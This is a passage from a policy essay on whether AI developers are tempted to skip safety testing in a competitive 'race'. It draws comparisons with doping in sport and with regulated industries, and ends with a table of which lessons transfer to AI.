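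The Commission could impose the third by restricting sales. The strength of that threat depends on how willing the Commission is to carry it out. European businesses that rely on a model would suffer if it disappeared, while a developer that earns most of its money elsewhere could carry on without them. A government that sees AI as a race between countries would be even more reluctant to take its own leading company off the market.

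A licence could make the fourth cost possible, because a regulator could revoke it and stop the developer from operating. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a licence to build a frontier model. Requiring one also wouldn't be enough without a real chance of being caught. Chile's car-testing stations could lose their licences but still became more lenient when a competitor arrived.

A temporary suspension might be a more believable threat than a permanent ban. If a regulator stopped the leading developer from releasing or training models for three months, even the developer of the best open model could close most of the 93-day gap between them. A company could fear losing its lead more than a fine of 3% of its turnover.

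## Where the comparison with sport and other industries holds and fails

Corner-cutting is much better documented in sport and older industries than in AI development. But AI developers differ from athletes and ordinary firms in ways that can make shortcuts more or less tempting, so some lessons apply to AI better than others.

### Close rivals and rewards for rank

Unlike an Olympic champion, who keeps the title for life, a leading AI model may hold its position for only a few weeks. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the most popular model in the coding tool Cursor changed almost every month in 2025. Several new Chinese models also came within a few percent of the best American ones at about a tenth of the price.

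A shortcut is less attractive when the lead it brings is short. Suppose skipping some tests gives a developer a lead worth $100 million a month but carries an expected penalty of $300 million. The shortcut is profitable only if the lead lasts more than three months.

Experts disagree about whether leads will stay short. A Lawfare article argues that AI has few network effects, meaning that a product doesn't become much more valuable as more people use it, so the first company has little protection from latecomers. The first *International AI Safety Report* said that AI did have network effects. Askell and colleagues cite research in which contests to stay ahead tend to end with one company dominating. A developer that expected this outcome would value a three-month lead far more than one that expected rivals to catch up.

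For now, AI developers probably have less incentive to take shortcuts for the sake of rank than Olympic finalists do, but more than most ordinary firms. A garage in New York, for example, can make a living without being the busiest in the city.

The leading AI companies are close together, which makes shortcuts more likely. Weightlifters took the most risk when they were near the medals, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are in a similar position. But three companies can watch one another and reach an agreement much more easily than thousands of garages could.

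### Hidden effort and suspicion

An AI developer can hide a shortcut more easily than an athlete can hide doping or a factory can hide pollution. Doping may be detectable in the athlete's blood, and an inspector can measure pollution at the chimney, but skipping a test usually leaves no sign in the model. The evidence is in schedules, records and employees' memories.

Outsiders can also misjudge how strong a competitor is. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong.

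When effort is hidden, suspicion alone can lead to cheating. In the earlier example of two racers, suppose the organisers withhold a forfeited prize and catch each cheat 13% of the time. Cheating lowers a racer's expected winnings by 0.4 if the rival is clean and raises them by 0.9 if the rival cheats. A racer can expect to win more by cheating once it thinks the rival is more than 0.4/1.3, or 31%, likely to cheat, so a false rumour could be enough to make both racers cheat.

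AI developers have some protection against such rumours, because people who change jobs know how careful their former employer was. METR, which assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, could also reassure each company about the other if both allowed it.

### No finish line

The Lowy Institute is unconvinced that AI development has a finish line and a single winner who gains a decisive advantage, as the word "race" suggests. A sprinter who cheats in an Olympic final has to get away with it only once, but AI developers face the same rivals with every release, so a company that cuts its testing has to consider how they will respond.

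Suppose a shortcut gains a developer 10 units now, but its rivals then stop cooperating with it, and it loses 2 units in every later round. The shortcut leaves the developer better off if it expects fewer than five further rounds, and worse off if it expects more. A race without an end can therefore encourage restraint, as in Fudenberg and Koh's models.

That advantage disappears if developers come to believe that the race is about to end. A company that thought its next model could build all its successors, and so keep the company permanently ahead, would care little about future rounds. Its position would be much like the sprinter's. While the race continues, developers also never get the break from competition that athletes have after a championship.

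AI developers can also enlarge or shrink the market they are competing for, whereas organisers announce an athlete's prize money in advance. A serious accident could frighten away customers or bring strict new laws, so each developer has a reason to want its rivals to be careful too.

### Rules and referees

AI developers can largely write their own rules and choose who tests them, which athletes can't do. Developers are therefore more likely to cut corners than athletes or drug companies facing a similar temptation.

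Governments could act as referees for AI development, but they often want a particular side to win. In May 2026, President Trump postponed signing an order that would have set up a voluntary system for companies to share new models with the government before release. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), he was concerned that the order could reduce the American lead over China, and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead". That may not have been the only reason, since some of Nextgov's sources for *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several technology executives couldn't attend the ceremony.

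Sport has had the same problem. Russian officials helped the country's athletes dope and hide it from testers. International sports bodies can at least exclude a country's team from a competition, but no international body has comparable power over AI developers.

### What later punishment can undo

Sports officials can correct a result years after the event. Some athletes have lost Olympic medals after retests, and officials can then give the medal to the next clean finisher. Even in sport this repairs only part of the damage, because the new medallist has missed the ceremony and probably some sponsorship.

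A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. But if it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model works, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Withdrawing a model also doesn't make rivals forget what they learned from it or undo what people have already done with it, and it can't reverse a disaster that has killed people.

Punishment also deters less when it comes late. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 units to a developer but carries a 50% chance of a fine of 30. If the fine comes at once, its expected cost is 15, so the developer is better off not taking the shortcut. If it comes eight years later and the developer discounts the future at 10% a year, the expected cost falls to about 7, and the shortcut becomes worth taking. By then the developer may also have gone bankrupt or become too powerful to punish.

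An athlete may discount a future penalty in the same way, but the public is in little danger while officials wait for a better doping test. With AI, the disaster officials want to prevent could happen during the wait. Askell and colleagues think responsible development requires a very low risk of irreversible catastrophe. Against that risk, an inspection before training or release is much more useful than an investigation afterwards. Regulators already check medicines and aircraft before they are released, so AI is closer to those industries than to sport.

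### Who gets hurt

A doping athlete mainly endangers their own health and cheats their rivals, whereas an AI developer that skips safety work can do enormous harm to people who have nothing to do with the race.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can take a shortcut that brings it $20 billion but adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would destroy the company and do $100 trillion of harm to everyone else. The developer's expected loss is $10 billion, so the shortcut is profitable in expectation. The expected loss to others is $1 trillion, which is 50 times what the developer gains. By contrast, an athlete who takes a drug with a 1% chance of killing them bears most of that risk.

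But AI developers risk more harm to themselves from their own product than many ordinary polluters do. A garage owner who passes a dirty car at inspection breathes only a tiny part of the extra pollution, while a loss of control over AI could kill a company's owners and staff along with everyone else. Rendall and colleagues warn that even the country that builds superintelligence first could lose power to it. For the same reason, Grace doubts that racing benefits those who race.

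A careless AI developer might provoke a military attack, a danger that has no equivalent in sport. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games about the future of AI. In some of them, weak safety measures at one country's leading companies led a rival state to use military force. People playing a game don't risk a real war, so this is weak evidence about what governments would do.

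### Copying, hiring and bargaining

Unlike a sprinter's speed, an AI developer's advantage can pass to rivals, who can adopt its methods, recruit its researchers and read the discoveries it publishes. These exchanges shorten leads and so reduce what a developer gains by cutting corners to get ahead. They can also spread safety methods.

Hiring can add to the rivalry too. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) note in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* that research groups compete for a limited pool of talented people. A developer may therefore hurry to release a model partly to impress researchers it hopes to recruit.

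Developers can also bargain. If finalists agreed to run slowly, officials would treat it as cheating the spectators, but an agreement between AI developers to slow down could protect the public. Askell and colleagues identify five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety:

- They trust one another.
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and its rivals don't.
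- A company gains little by exploiting its rivals' restraint.
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

AI developers meet the last condition if the danger is large. They do worst on trust, because the heads of the leading companies distrust one another. The third condition is also hard to meet, because a company that slows down alone could lose its lead within weeks. Outside monitoring could help with both.

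Competitors can also misuse their influence. Han and colleagues mention that a developer might launch a cyberattack to slow a rival instead of reporting the rival's unsafe conduct. On balance, though, developers have more ways to escape a dangerous race than athletes do.

### Does calling it a race make it one?

Some researchers object to the word "race". Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh warn that talk of a race for strategic advantage carries risks beyond those of an actual race. Han and colleagues think belief in such a race, "whether real or not", could lead people to cut corners on safety. A developer who constantly hears that rivals are rushing may conclude that caution is pointless, and those rivals may reason the same way.

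Race language has been useful to opponents of regulation. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the publication Transformer, describes a campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. The campaign's website, which the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded, warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor vetoed the bill, but this doesn't show that the warning persuaded him.

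The article also questions whether China is in the race that American companies describe. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started a huge project to build AGI and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI focuses on using it throughout the economy and doesn't mention AGI. Several heads of Chinese AI companies do say they want to build AGI, though their companies have invested far less than their American competitors.

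American talk of a race may strengthen the people in China who want one. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that a new White House plan's opening declaration of a race for global dominance had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safeguards. This is one person's account, and Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his original warning.

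People who defend the word "race" reply that the rivalry exists whatever anyone calls it. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh partly agree, saying the language reflects real changes in strategy. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete for customers, researchers and investors without the word. Trump might still have wanted to protect the American lead if he had thought of it as an ordinary economic advantage.

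The reply is stronger for companies than for countries. The leading American companies plainly compete to build the most capable models, but it is less clear that the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. A mistaken belief about a foreign rival can have real effects. In the late 1950s, American experts believed they were in a desperate race with the Soviet Union and had fallen behind in long-range missiles. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), this "missile gap" didn't exist.

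### Evidence on the effect of race language

Experiments show that the name of a game can affect how people play it. Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004), in *The Name of the Game*, had American students and Israeli pilots and flight instructors play several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do badly if both betray. The researchers called it the "Wall Street Game" for some players and the "Community Game" for others. The name affected players' choices much more than their reputation for cooperating did.

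According to a teaching note from the law school Mitchell Hamline (2024), people cooperated far less when the game was named after Wall Street, and most of them ended up with fewer points. But these players had little information besides the name. The head of an AI company knows a great deal about rival companies and has much more at stake, so a label may matter less.

In a 2025 Gallup poll of 3,128 American adults, 39% supported developing AI weapons, and 53% did when asked to suppose that another country was building them (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025). The second question asked people to assume something different about a rival, so the increase doesn't show the effect of the word "race".

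GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* reports a closer test. The researchers told all participants that an AI arms race between the two countries was beginning, then gave some of them a short news article. An article urging the United States to stay ahead of China hardly changed anyone's views. One that quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war reduced agreement with more military spending on AI by 27%. A third, which described the same risk but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people, had little effect.

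The large effect of one warning may therefore have depended on its exact wording or on who gave it. The experiment also couldn't measure the effect of race language itself, because every participant had read that a race was under way.

Talk of a race with China doesn't always turn voters against regulation. In April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead, according to Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026). The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI policy, found in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) that support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight questions. The questions differed in the policy they proposed as well as in their wording, so the results don't isolate the effect of any particular phrase.

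No one seems to have tested whether race language changes the decisions of people who build AI. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, all the participants played companies competing in a race, so the results can't show whether that description affected their choices. Researchers could repeat the experiment with the same payoffs but tell half the players that they were working on parallel projects. If those players chose the safe option more often, race language would be causing some of the unsafe choices. For now, there is better evidence that people respond to what they believe a rival is doing, so accurate information about rivals would probably help more than replacing the word "race".

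### Which lessons transfer

| Lesson from sport or another industry | Does it apply to AI? | Reason or necessary change |
|---|---|---|
| Watch competitors closely when they are near a valuable position | Yes | The leading developers are close together |
| Don't let competitors choose their own inspectors | Yes | Developers still choose most of their evaluators |
| Take away a cheat's winnings as well as imposing a fine | With changes | A regulator could suspend training or sales, but must act before the lead becomes permanent |
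| Keep evidence so that officials can check it again later | With changes | Developers should keep test records, but the main checks must come before the danger |
| Correct the result after the event | No | Officials can reassign a medal but can't reverse a catastrophe |
| Forbid competitors to agree to hold back | No | An agreement to slow down could protect the public |
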